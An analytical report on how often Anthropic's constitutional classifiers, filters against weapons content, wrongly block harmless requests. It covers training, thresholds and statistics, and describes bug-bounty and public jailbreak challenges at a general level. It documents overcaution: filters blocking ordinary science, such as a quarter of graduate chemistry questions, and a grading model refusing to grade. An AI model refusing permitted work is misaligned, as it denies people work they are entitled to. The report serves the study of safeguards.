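# How often Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refuse harmless requests

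## What are constitutional classifiers, and how is a benign refusal counted?

Constitutional classifiers are automated filters that the AI company Anthropic runs alongside Claude, its family of language models. They score users' messages and Claude's replies, and they stop exchanges that look like help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They are named after the classifier constitution, a list of prohibited and permitted content that staff write and a language model turns into training examples. Anthropic has a separate constitution for Claude's character and conduct. Weapons work and ordinary science share much of their vocabulary, so the filters also stop some harmless requests, many of them from biologists and chemists. Such a stop is called a benign refusal or, in statistics, a false positive.

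AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of safeguards that Anthropic's scaling policy requires for models that could significantly help people with basic science training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic first applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed them. The company wanted filters because the previous level relied on training Claude to refuse, and according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), almost anyone could by then easily find and use universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that get a model past its safeguards on nearly all questions in a field.

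Anthropic's threat model is narrow. It describes a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and the first filters on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. By the company's own account, the filters block more than intended. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the measures are not meant to hide single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, "although they often do prevent this".

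### From a written rule to a block

Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a simple example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The research paper of the same name, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), includes a full constitution for chemical weapons. Its prohibited categories cover acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly restricted class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The much longer list of permitted topics includes common medicines, batteries, soap, fireworks, chromatography and even "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". It also includes plainly harmful topics outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons content and other safeguards handle the rest.

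The long permitted list is used to teach the classifier where the boundary is. Sharma and colleagues found that training on examples generated from this list improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. In early experiments, they also reduced false positives by adding wrongly blocked topics to the list and retraining. The constitution for Claude Opus 4 had a third class between permitted and prohibited, for uses that could be permissible but also bear on the threat model. Much dual-use research, meaning work that serves both medicine and weapons development, belongs in this class, which is the hardest to handle with a written rule.

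Anthropic generates training data with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to assist without being trained to avoid harm. This model writes questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. Software then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic also adds a pool of harmless material from outside contractors; the researchers did not use customers' conversations for it. The data are therefore mostly a language model's approximation of what people ask. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the second generation, suggests that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

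The 2025 design trains two classifiers on these examples, each of them a language model in its own right.

The input classifier checks the user's side of the conversation before Claude answers. It is trained to classify by predicting the next word. A template wraps the conversation in a description of the task and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. The score comes from the probability the classifier assigns to each ending. The template also includes an instruction to flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher, regardless of what the cipher hides. Blocking a harmless puzzle written in code would therefore count as correct, though the user who wrote it would probably consider the block a mistake.

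As Claude writes an answer, it produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, each example has one label for the whole answer. The training procedure adds up the errors between the estimate at each position and that label, plus a term for ordinary next-word prediction, which acts as a regulariser. Over the course of training, it gradually replaces the estimate at each position with the highest estimate up to that point. This matches how the filter behaves in use, where the first score above the limit ends the answer, regardless of what would have followed. In the paper's sample of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, answers averaged about 607 tokens, so an answer of average length has to stay under the limit about six hundred times in a row.

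That limit is the threshold, the score above which the system blocks. Lowering it catches more misuse but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within a fixed allowance of false positives. The allowance was an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points over a model without classifiers on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. It was a rate of 5% on single questions from the same collection, and an increase of 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusal. Cunningham and colleagues generally set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Engineers therefore partly choose a low refusal rate on everyday chat in advance, and the experiment measures how much protection they can get at that rate.

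Some benign refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) includes a diagram with a "safety margin" next to the dangerous material. This margin contains content that is very likely benign but that the company blocks out of caution. A count of false positives includes both these deliberate refusals and the classifier's mistakes.

For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. To save computing power, they first screen all traffic with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activations as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the exchange is refused. Training also averages the probe's scores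 over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single high score does not cause a harmless answer to be refused. Most exchanges that the probe flags still finish normally. "Flagged" can therefore mean either "sent to the exchange classifier" or "refused", and only a refusal affects the user.

### Refusals by Claude and blocks by a classifier

Claude can also decline a request itself. In a model refusal, Claude writes a reply declining the request, usually with some explanation, and the user can respond. A classifier is separate from Claude and can block an answer before the first word or partway through, regardless of what Claude would have said.

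In principle, programmers who build on Claude can tell a block from a model refusal. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a block ends the response with a machine-readable code, the stop reason "refusal", whereas a model refusal arrives as ordinary text. The blocked response still registers as a success, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it.

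People using the finished app often have no such clue, because they see only what the developer chose to show. In the 2025 version of that page, Anthropic told developers that a block came with no message and that they had to supply their own. The same block could therefore appear as a cut-off answer, a blank, or a line such as "Claude can't help with that". On another page from the same period, Anthropic added to the confusion by describing the stop reason as Claude itself having refused over safety concerns.

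The documentation has since improved but is still not fully consistent. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that blocks and model refusals are distinct, but also that both appear under the same stop reason, with a category field to identify the classifier. This conflicts with the other page, where model refusals are plain text. The category can also be empty, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes as a normal and permanent value. If an app sends blocked requests to another Claude model, its users may see no refusal, only an answer from a model they did not choose. Anthropic's own apps now switch models visibly, or pause the conversation if the user has turned switching off.

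For these reasons, a complaint that "Claude refused my question" is weak evidence about the classifiers in particular.

### Three ways to count

Published figures on refusals come from three different calculations, and writers, Anthropic's included, tend to slide from one to another.

The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier blocks. Cunningham and colleagues define it as "the proportion of queries refused" and give 0.05% for their final system. They measured it in a shadow deployment, running the classifier on real users' traffic and recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The flag rate is easy to compute because nobody has to judge whether each block was right, but it therefore counts blocked harmful requests along with blocked harmless ones.

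The second measure is the increase in refusals, which is the refusal rate with classifiers minus the rate without them. The 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues report is an increase of this kind. This measure leaves out every block on a request that Claude would have refused anyway. In their test on chemistry conversations, for instance, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The increase is 3.4 percentage points, no matter how many of the conversations Claude refused the classifiers also flagged.

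Only the false-positive rate measures benign refusals directly. It is the share of requests already judged harmless that the classifier blocks. Exam questions are a convenient source of such requests. The classifiers behind the 0.38-point increase blocked 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. But few people send Claude exam questions, so a rate measured this way reflects a field's hard material rather than its everyday work.

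All three can be calculated from one hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, of which 100 are for help with weapons. The classifier blocks 80 of the weapons requests and 40 harmless ones. Without the classifier, Claude would have declined 60 of those 80 and 5 of those 40.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 120 blocks ÷ 100,000 requests | 0.12% |
| Increase over unguarded model | (120 − 65) ÷ 100,000 requests | 0.055 points |
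| False-positive rate | 40 wrong blocks ÷ 99,900 harmless requests | 0.04% |

Anthropic's announcements confuse these measures. The first described the 0.38-point increase as applying to "harmless user queries", though it was measured on a random sample of traffic. The post on the second generation described 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", though the paper's figure is for all queries. It also compared the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which is a different measure. The wrong label matters little for the 0.05% on its own. Nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, and some of the blocks were presumably right, so the share of harmless requests blocked across all users should be about 0.05% or less.

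A refusal rate per query is also not interchangeable with a rate per conversation, because a conversation can contain many queries. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues report on queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, a conversation of twenty queries would have about a 1% chance of containing a block. This is only an illustration, since real blocks are surely not independent: someone who asks one question about viruses tends to ask another.

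### Why a small overall rate can hide a large one

None of the all-traffic figures describes the experience of a biologist. An overall rate is an average over fields, weighted by how much traffic each field contributes:

overall rate = sum over all fields of (share of traffic in the field × block rate within the field)

Suppose biology makes up 1% of traffic, the overall block rate is 0.05%, and every block falls on a biology request. The classifier then blocks 5% of biology requests (0.05% ÷ 1%), or one in 20, compared with one in 2,000 across all traffic. If all the blocks fell in a smaller field with 0.1% of traffic, half of that field's requests would be blocked, and the overall rate would still be 0.05%.

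The evidence suggests that real blocks cluster in certain fields, though they will not all fall in one. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on general traffic and by 3.4 points on chemistry conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and conventional classifiers to refuse the same share of general chat, 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the conventional classifiers did.

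The formula also complicates comparisons over time, because each subject's share of traffic can change while the classifier stays the same. Suppose the classifier blocks 5% of biology requests and nothing else, and biology's share of traffic falls from 2% to 1% because more programmers sign up. The overall rate halves, from 0.10% to 0.05%, even though the classifier blocks as many biology requests as before.

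## How many harmless requests did the research versions refuse?

Anthropic published its first refusal rates in early 2025, a few months before it switched the classifiers on for customers. Sharma and colleagues tested three systems on conversations from Claude.ai. One refused about 44% of the traffic and another about 1.74%. The third had the narrowest scope, with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons, and it added 0.38 percentage points to what Claude already refused on its own. The paper's abstract and Anthropic's announcement both cite the 0.38 figure.

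| System | Weapons covered | Classifiers built from | Refusals on Claude.ai | How the team tested its protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-bounty prototype | CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 44% of traffic | 183 active participants over two months |
| Improved method, same constitution | CBRN | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 1.74% of traffic | replay of queries from the bounty |
| Chemical-weapons version | chemical only | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 points above Claude alone | machine-generated attacks |

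All three research classifiers guarded versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so their refusal rates don't show how often Claude's users have harmless requests refused today.

### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic built the first system to test whether classifiers could withstand determined attackers at all. It worked with HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for security flaws, to invite 405 people, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. About 183 took part actively, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

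The filter that achieved this was far too strict for customers. Sharma and colleagues prioritized robustness in both its design and its thresholds, and they call the resulting refusal rates impractically high. The 44% includes all flagged conversations, harmful or not, but at that rate nearly all of the refused conversations must have been harmless.

One participant, Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, found that the system often refused "basic, non-malicious questions" about biology, chemistry and other subjects, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article. He gave no examples or counts, but his account is consistent with a filter that refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

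The strictness also makes Anthropic's count of participants less reliable. The company counted people as active once they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times, presumably to identify those who were seriously attacking. But if the 44% refusal rate held for single questions, someone who asked 15 harmless ones would have been blocked six or seven times on average, enough to count as active.

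### The same scope at 1.74%, a narrower one at 0.38 points

The team then rebuilt the classifiers with better training methods and on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Under the prototype's constitution, refusals fell to about 1.74% of traffic, a 25-fold drop. Protection did not seem to suffer. When the researchers ran a random tenth of the bounty queries against each system, about 0.5% of the attacks succeeded against the prototype, and fewer succeeded against the rebuilt classifiers. Sharma and colleagues caution, however, that nobody had attacked the new system itself. People adapt their attacks to the filter they face, and the bounty participants had faced only the prototype.

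For the chemical-weapons version, the team wrote a new constitution and tested the result on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro users, where the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. The sample left out business customers and developers who use Claude through its programming interface, so it probably didn't include company research laboratories. The share of machine-generated jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

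The 1.74% rate for the system covering the full range of weapons was more than four times the 0.38-point increase in refusals that Anthropic advertised for the narrower system. The narrower constitution is the obvious explanation, since both systems used broadly the same method, but their training data also differed in other ways, so the paper does not show how much of the gap is due to scope. The two numbers may also measure different things. Sharma and colleagues describe the 1.74% as a false-positive rate on production traffic and do not say whether they subtracted Claude's own refusals, as they did for the 0.38. If they did not, the gap between the systems is smaller than it looks.

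Anthropic's announcement made this easy to miss. The company introduced the prototype as a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, then gave the 0.38 figure for an "updated version" without mentioning that the update covered only one of the four. It did say that its public demo was about chemical weapons. Press coverage was similarly general. VentureBeat, for instance, reported that the method worked while minimising over-refusals.

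Anthropic also disclosed in the announcement that the thousands of hours of human attacks were directed at the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. The system with the low refusal rate had been tested only against automated attacks. When the paper appeared, Anthropic had therefore not shown that a single system could both withstand months of human attacks and refuse few harmless requests.

### What brought the rate down

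Sharma and colleagues credit three changes for the lower false-positive rate: a much longer list of permitted content, recalibrated thresholds, and more translated, paraphrased and restyled copies of each training example. In an appendix, they also credit more training data and better training settings. They do not say how much each change contributed to the 25-fold drop, and they acknowledge that they have not confirmed all of their practical advice in controlled experiments.

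The evidence is best for the permitted list, which brought a gain of over 40% in attacks caught. The test didn't measure a reduction in refusals because the researchers held the false-positive rate fixed and let the threshold vary. If a classifier gives high scores to requests about both soap-making and nerve agents, the threshold must be high enough to let the soap-making requests through, and some nerve-agent requests then get through too. Better training data separate the scores, which lets engineers either catch more attacks at the same refusal rate or refuse fewer harmless requests at the same level of protection.

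A follow-up experiment removed one part of the list at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, or harmful topics outside chemistry, such as fraud and hacking. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single part mattered most for both. Apparently the classifiers need to learn to let through alarming requests outside their scope as well as harmless chemistry.

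Some of the improvement came from leaving out some training data. The team had a language model generate attacks automatically, but classifiers trained on every successful attack refused too much. Many of those attacks had drifted from the forbidden question they started from, so the classifiers learned to block text with little harmful content. The supposedly harmless examples from the same process also caused problems because they were too similar to the prohibited categories. The researchers left all of this material out when training the chemical-weapons version.

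The team also trained the classifiers from a raw language model instead of a finished assistant, which gave better classifiers. A finished assistant has already been trained to refuse some requests. It may have learned to treat any talk of explosives as harmful, whereas the chemical-weapons constitution covered explosives only where they relate to chemical weapons. Trained classifiers also did better than a model that was simply given instructions. The team tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter with only a written description of the task, with room to reason first, and with 32 worked examples. All three variants added more refusals on Claude.ai than the trained classifiers did.

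The thresholds are harder to judge, since recalibrating them can lower refusals without improving the classifier. The team allowed false positives on up to 5% of single WildChat questions, and a filter that came near that limit would serve users poorly. The limit for longer conversations was ten times as strict, at 0.5 percentage points. The 0.38 points later measured on Claude.ai is just under that limit, but the two numbers come from different collections of data, so the match may be partly luck.

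None of the limits, including the one on OR-Bench, covered advanced science, so a pair of thresholds could meet them all and still block a large share of graduate-level chemistry questions.

### Was the increase "not statistically significant"?

Anthropic reported in its announcement that the 0.38-point increase in refusals was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. This means the 19 additional refusals (0.38% of 5,000) could be due to chance.

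Whether they could depends on the comparison. The error bars in the paper and the announcement are 95% confidence intervals that the team computed for each system separately, from the standard error of a proportion. For a refusal rate p among n conversations, that is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

To compare two systems on this footing, one combines their standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

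The calculation requires the rate at which Claude refused without classifiers, which the paper shows only as a bar in a chart. If that rate was 1%, or 50 conversations, the rate with classifiers would be 1.38%, or 69 conversations. The standard errors of the two rates would be 0.14 and 0.16 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.22 points. The 95% interval for the increase would then run from −0.05 to 0.81 percentage points. This interval includes zero, so the increase would be "not significant". It would also not be significant for any other starting rate above roughly 0.76%.

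This method treats the two rates as if they came from two unrelated groups of 5,000 conversations. In such a case one group might happen to contain more alarming requests than the other, and a gap of 19 would mean little. Here the systems were apparently judged on one and the same sample, and a paired comparison, which looks at each conversation under both systems, would make better use of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for both methods and recommends the paired one wherever practicable. Miller works at Anthropic and published this advice three months before the announcement. The variance of a paired difference is smaller by an amount that depends on how strongly the two sets of results go together:

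paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × covariance ÷ n

A model with a filter and the same model without it agree on nearly everything, so the correction is large.

The system's design suggests that a classifier can only add refusals, because it can block Claude's answers but can't make Claude answer a request it has declined. Anthropic has not published this as a result. If the inference is right, the difference between the systems is 19 conversations that changed from answered to refused, with none changing the other way.

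| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the increase | 0.22 points | 0.09 points |
| 95% interval | −0.05 to 0.81 points | 0.21 to 0.55 points |
| Depends on Claude's own refusal rate? | yes (1% assumed here) | no |

If each changed conversation had been equally likely to go either way, all 19 would go the same way about once in 262,000 trials. The evidence for an increase is even stronger than this, because when a filter can only add refusals, a single extra block shows that its true effect is above zero. The size of the increase is less certain, since 19 cases are only enough to place it roughly between one conversation in 480 and one in 180.

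The argument is weaker if the researchers generated fresh answers for the guarded system. Claude's answers vary from one run to the next, so Claude itself may have declined a few requests in one run and not in the other. Some conversations would then have changed from refusal to answer, and 19 would be the net result of changes in both directions. For a separate test on chemistry conversations, Sharma and colleagues describe generating Claude's answers once and then running the classifiers over them, which removes the problem, but they don't say whether they did this for the 5,000. Even with fresh answers, chance becomes a reasonable explanation only if about 95 conversations changed, some 57 towards refusal and 38 away from it, which would be a lot of random variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats this variation between runs as a separate source of error and recommends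 averaging over repeated answers as well as pairing, which lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

The phrase was correct for the comparison Anthropic chose, but that comparison was the wrong one for the question. The increase was almost certainly real but small, and no statistical test can settle whether it was small enough for practical use. In 2025 the researchers wrote that the classifiers maintained "deployment viability" at this refusal rate and a 23.7% increase in computing cost. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, a group that included Sharma, wrote that the same two numbers had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. By then they were presenting a successor with a flag rate of 0.05%, and the contrast with the old figures helped their case for it.

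### Chemistry, from school exams to graduate problems

The paper's appendices contain three rates for chemistry in particular, all of them for the chemical-weapons version.

| Material | Share blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions in MMLU | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions in GPQA | 26.05% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused |

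MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam with school and college-level chemistry questions. The classifiers blocked about 1.5% of those questions and about 25% of GPQA's graduate-level problems. These are published exam questions, so the blocks were almost certainly mistakes. Each block also lowers the model's score when the exam is used to measure its ability.

The WildChat figure comes from questions closer to what ordinary people ask. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label every conversation in the collection as related to chemistry or not, kept those it labeled as related with at least 99% confidence, and drew 500 single questions and 500 longer conversations from them at random. Claude refused 36 of the 1,000 and the classifiers blocked another 34 (3.4%), nearly doubling the number of refusals. Because of sampling error, the 3.4% could be off by about one percentage point either way.

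The true rate of mistakes may have been lower or higher than 3.4%. Sharma and colleagues call the conversations benign, but they instructed the labelling model to check only whether a conversation requested information about chemistry. Nobody seems to have checked for harm, so a few of the 34 blocked conversations may have deserved a block. The true rate may instead have been higher because the team had also used WildChat to set the thresholds, so the classifiers were tested on data from the same source used to tune them. Most of the conversations were probably also simpler than a chemist's daily work, since the labelling model was told to count a question about the formula of table salt as chemistry.

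A good part of the 19 extra refusals probably went to people who were not asking about chemistry. If chemistry conversations on Claude.ai drew extra blocks at the 3.4% rate, and the classifiers blocked nothing else, chemistry would have to make up 11% of all conversations (0.38 ÷ 3.4) to produce the overall increase. That seems far too much for a general chat service. The paper doesn't break down the 19 refusals, but one plausible source of those unrelated to chemistry is the input classifier's rule against ciphers, along with an instruction to flag any text too garbled to understand.

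Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers did badly on GPQA because judging hard technical material takes expertise that a small model may lack. As evidence, they compare classifiers of different sizes, each set to the same level of robustness, and find that larger ones generally block fewer of the chemistry questions in both exams. They therefore expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

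The trend is encouraging, but it only weakly supports so broad a forecast. The researchers fixed robustness at 20% for this comparison, whereas the full system stopped over 95% of attacks in its own test. At 20%, a classifier needs to react only to the clearest cases. The comparison doesn't show how the same classifier would treat graduate chemistry if it had to catch nearly everything. A larger model also evidently helps only when the training data and thresholds are right. The prototype's classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is larger than Haiku, and they refused 44% of all traffic.

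Gaps in the permitted list may also explain part of the GPQA result. This is again an inference, but the list strongly supports it. Nearly all of its chemistry entries describe household products, industry in general terms, or school lessons, such as cosmetics, adhesives, water purification, and "high-school level chemistry lab procedures". Multi-step synthesis of unfamiliar molecules, which is routine work for organic chemists, hardly appears. The prohibited list explicitly names synthesis and purification, though only for the most tightly restricted chemicals. A classifier trained on examples from these two lists would have many harmful examples of advanced chemistry but few harmless ones, and might well learn to treat difficulty itself as a warning sign.

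If that is right, better examples would help more quickly than bigger classifiers. The researchers' early success with adding wrongly blocked topics to the list also suggests this. Both explanations could be true, and the paper includes no experiment that would separate them. A simple one would keep the classifier the same size, add graduate chemistry to the permitted list, and test on GPQA again.

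### The public challenge of February 2025

Between 3 and 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the new classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The demo drew 13,960 people and more than 800,000 chats. Anthropic's main figures of 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort cover only people who got past at least one question.

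The system held for five days. On the last two days, four entrants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and the company paid $55,000 in prizes. This was the first large human test of classifiers trained with the improved method. The stricter prototype had done better in the bounty, where it held for two months, but the comparison is rough because the questions, entrants and rules all differed.

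The challenge produced no refusal rate for harmless requests, and in its post on the results Anthropic promised only to keep reducing over-refusals. The rate is missing partly because Anthropic wanted to know whether people could get past the filter, a goal that HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes in the same terms. Nearly all participants were trying to extract forbidden answers, so the share of chats that the classifiers blocked would not have shown how often they refuse requests in ordinary use.

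Anthropic could still have measured how often the demo's classifiers refused harmless requests. The 800,000 chats must have included many harmless ones, from people who were testing the limits or just looking around. Anthropic could have had chemists mark the harmless requests in a sample, then counted how many the classifiers blocked. This would have given a false-positive rate for questions near the boundary, which matter most to working scientists and are hardest to find in everyday traffic. Anthropic also did not state whether the demo used the same classifiers that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on Claude.ai, so that figure may not apply to the demo.

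The post gives some refusal rates, but they are for the automatic grader rather than the classifiers. Anthropic used Claude to decide whether a participant had passed a question, by comparing the participant's result with an answer from a model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question, presumably because the texts it was comparing were about chemical weapons.

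These refusals came from the model that graded submissions, so they don't count toward the classifiers' refusal rate on harmless requests. They had little effect on the contest. Most of the people affected just ran the grader again. Anthropic later calculated that a better grader would have passed about 1% of the refused submissions for the fourth question and changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It also regraded the work of two participants who had stopped one question short of the end.

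Robey's complaint about basic biology and chemistry questions does not fill the gap, because he was describing the much stricter prototype used in the bug bounty. The article with his remarks appeared on the day the challenge opened, and by then Anthropic had already responded that newer versions made fewer such mistakes.

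## What happened to ordinary users when Claude Opus 4 shipped with the classifiers?

On 22 May 2025, three months after the public challenge, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with constitutional classifiers running on customers' conversations. The company did not publish the share of harmless requests the classifiers blocked at launch, and well-documented individual cases from the rest of 2025 are hard to find. The best evidence of what went wrong is Anthropic's advice to users, which lists things that set off the classifiers by mistake. These include biology, but also the identifiers that programmers' tools attach to saved versions of code.

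### A precaution aimed first at biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day but put the new classifiers only on Opus 4. Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests related to CBRN weapons, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic's report on activating the safeguards mentions virus acquisition tasks as one area where Opus 4 was stronger. Sonnet 4, the smaller and cheaper model, had improved less. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 but could not rule out that Opus 4 did.

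Anthropic therefore switched the protections on as a precaution, partly to get practice in running them. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that, according to Anthropic's chief scientist, the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons. The blogger thezvi approved of the decision in *Claude 4 You*, arguing that what matters is which dangers a company can rule out. Anthropic kept the option of removing the filters if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Instead it extended them to Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model released in September 2025.

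The first version of the classifiers covered only biological weapons, which was less than the publicity suggested. Anthropic announced that the classifiers would block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information", and NBC DFW listed all four types of weapon in its report. The restriction appears only in a footnote to the activation report, where the company added that it was considering some of the other threats. At launch, the classifiers should therefore have let through questions about reactors or pesticides.

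Anthropic's example of an unintended block was the formula for sarin, a chemical weapon and so outside the classifiers' biological scope. Anthropic wrote in the activation report that the measures "often" block it, but in the announcement only that they "may incidentally" do so. The biology classifiers may have reacted to chemistry as well, Claude itself may have declined these questions, or Anthropic may have been thinking of its earlier chemical-weapons classifiers. In any case, the company warned customers from the first day that they might not get some textbook facts.

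### No published launch rate

In the activation report, Anthropic calls false positives inevitable in any classifier system. It says it had reduced them "significantly" between the research phase and production, expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and would use customers' feedback to refine the classifiers.

Neither that report nor the longer one on deployment safeguards gives a false-positive rate for real traffic. Without a baseline, "significantly" could mean almost anything. A fall from the bug-bounty prototype's 44% to 5%, for instance, would be significant but still intolerable for customers. Anthropic says in the safeguards report that it targeted a lower false-positive rate for the systems it was preparing to release than for the system in the public challenge. It gives no number for either, and a target doesn't show how often the released systems actually refused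 harmless requests.

Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers that review conversations afterwards, and wrote that this monitoring would let it identify the false positive rate. The public safeguards report is a redacted version of an internal report, which may give that rate.

The public version does include three percentages that a reader could easily mistake for launch refusal rates.

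| Test questions | Share blocked | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% | coverage by a pre-release classifier |
| VCT, a test of virology knowledge | 72.3% | coverage by a pre-release classifier |
| Biology questions in GPQA | 17.9%, rising to 21.5% | false positives before and after an experimental retraining |

For the first two tests, Anthropic counted a question as covered if the classifiers blocked either the question or Claude's answer, and it wanted coverage to be high. It did not expect 100%, because both tests leave out the questions most directly related to its threat model. VCT, the virology test, excludes some clearly hazardous information, but the classifiers still blocked nearly three quarters of what remained. If the released classifiers were similar, a virologist who asked Opus 4 questions of this kind would have been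 blocked most of the time, and Anthropic would have counted many of those blocks as successes.

The GPQA figures come from an experiment on how quickly Anthropic could respond to a new jailbreak. The team split about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming by date, used a language model to write variations on the older attacks, and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Wrong blocks on the biology questions rose by 3.6 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth. Anthropic thinks the retrained classifier blocked more biology in general, and expects that adding more examples of harmless advanced biology would help. More harmless examples might also help with chemistry, where the permitted list has gaps.

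This experiment also suggests how the false-positive rate could gradually rise after a launch, since each urgent repair trains the classifier on new attacks and may make it more likely to block harmless questions about related science. Training a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two, though deploying it can take days. The filter on Opus 4 could therefore have changed several times during 2025 while the model kept its name, so two complaints a few months apart may be about different classifiers.

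Anthropic also used smaller classifiers in production than in the public challenge, which probably made things worse for scientists in particular. Sharma and colleagues had found that, at equal robustness, smaller classifiers generally block more chemistry exam questions. Given the lower overall target and the smaller classifiers, most users may have had fewer wrong blocks than the research results implied, while people with difficult biology questions may have had more. Anthropic has published nothing about the launch version that would confirm or rule this out.

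Anthropic also did not intend to let through every question that looks innocent. In its safeguards report, it considers an attacker who asks about topics that seem benign and uses the answers for weapons work. It thought this unlikely to succeed because the classifiers "are designed to block attempts to obtain harmful uplift through benign queries". A student who asks one such question for a course has no way of knowing that it resembles a step in an attacker's plan.

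### What users saw

Developers who connected their own software to Claude could have a response blocked mid-sentence, and Anthropic charged them for the text produced up to that point. They then had to delete or rewrite the turn that had set off the filter, or the refusals would continue. This was a small chore in a short chat, but an automated assistant halfway through a long task would stop working unless its developer had planned for the problem.

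Users of the Claude apps got an error message when the classifiers flagged a chat. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* explains that the filters sometimes flag normal content, and suggests rephrasing the message, sending feedback, or continuing the conversation with Sonnet 4. *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, by pell, quotes a later notice, from May 2026, that appeared after a question about how to develop a hantavirus vaccine. The notice, headed "Chat paused", said that Opus 4.7's safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats" and still offered Sonnet 4, by then a year old, as the way to continue.

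Anthropic gave developers much the same advice, suggesting that those who often received refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1, the August 2025 update of Opus 4, try Sonnet 4 instead. In another help page, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, it recommended that developers' software detect the block, send the request to Sonnet 4, and keep a log so that they could look for patterns in the false positives.

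Falling back to Sonnet 4 was sensible for safety, since Anthropic had already concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter protections. It also meant that wrongly blocked users could usually still get an answer, though a weaker one. Biologists had the most to lose from the switch. Anthropic had found Opus 4 substantially more capable than Sonnet 4 on its weapons-related tests, including the virology tasks, and a virologist would presumably be paying for some of that ability.

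In August 2025, Anthropic gave Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a chat as a last resort after a user had repeatedly ignored attempts at redirection, or when a user explicitly asked. Claude made this decision independently of the classifiers, so a complaint that Opus had "ended my chat" could refer to Claude's decision or to a classifier block.

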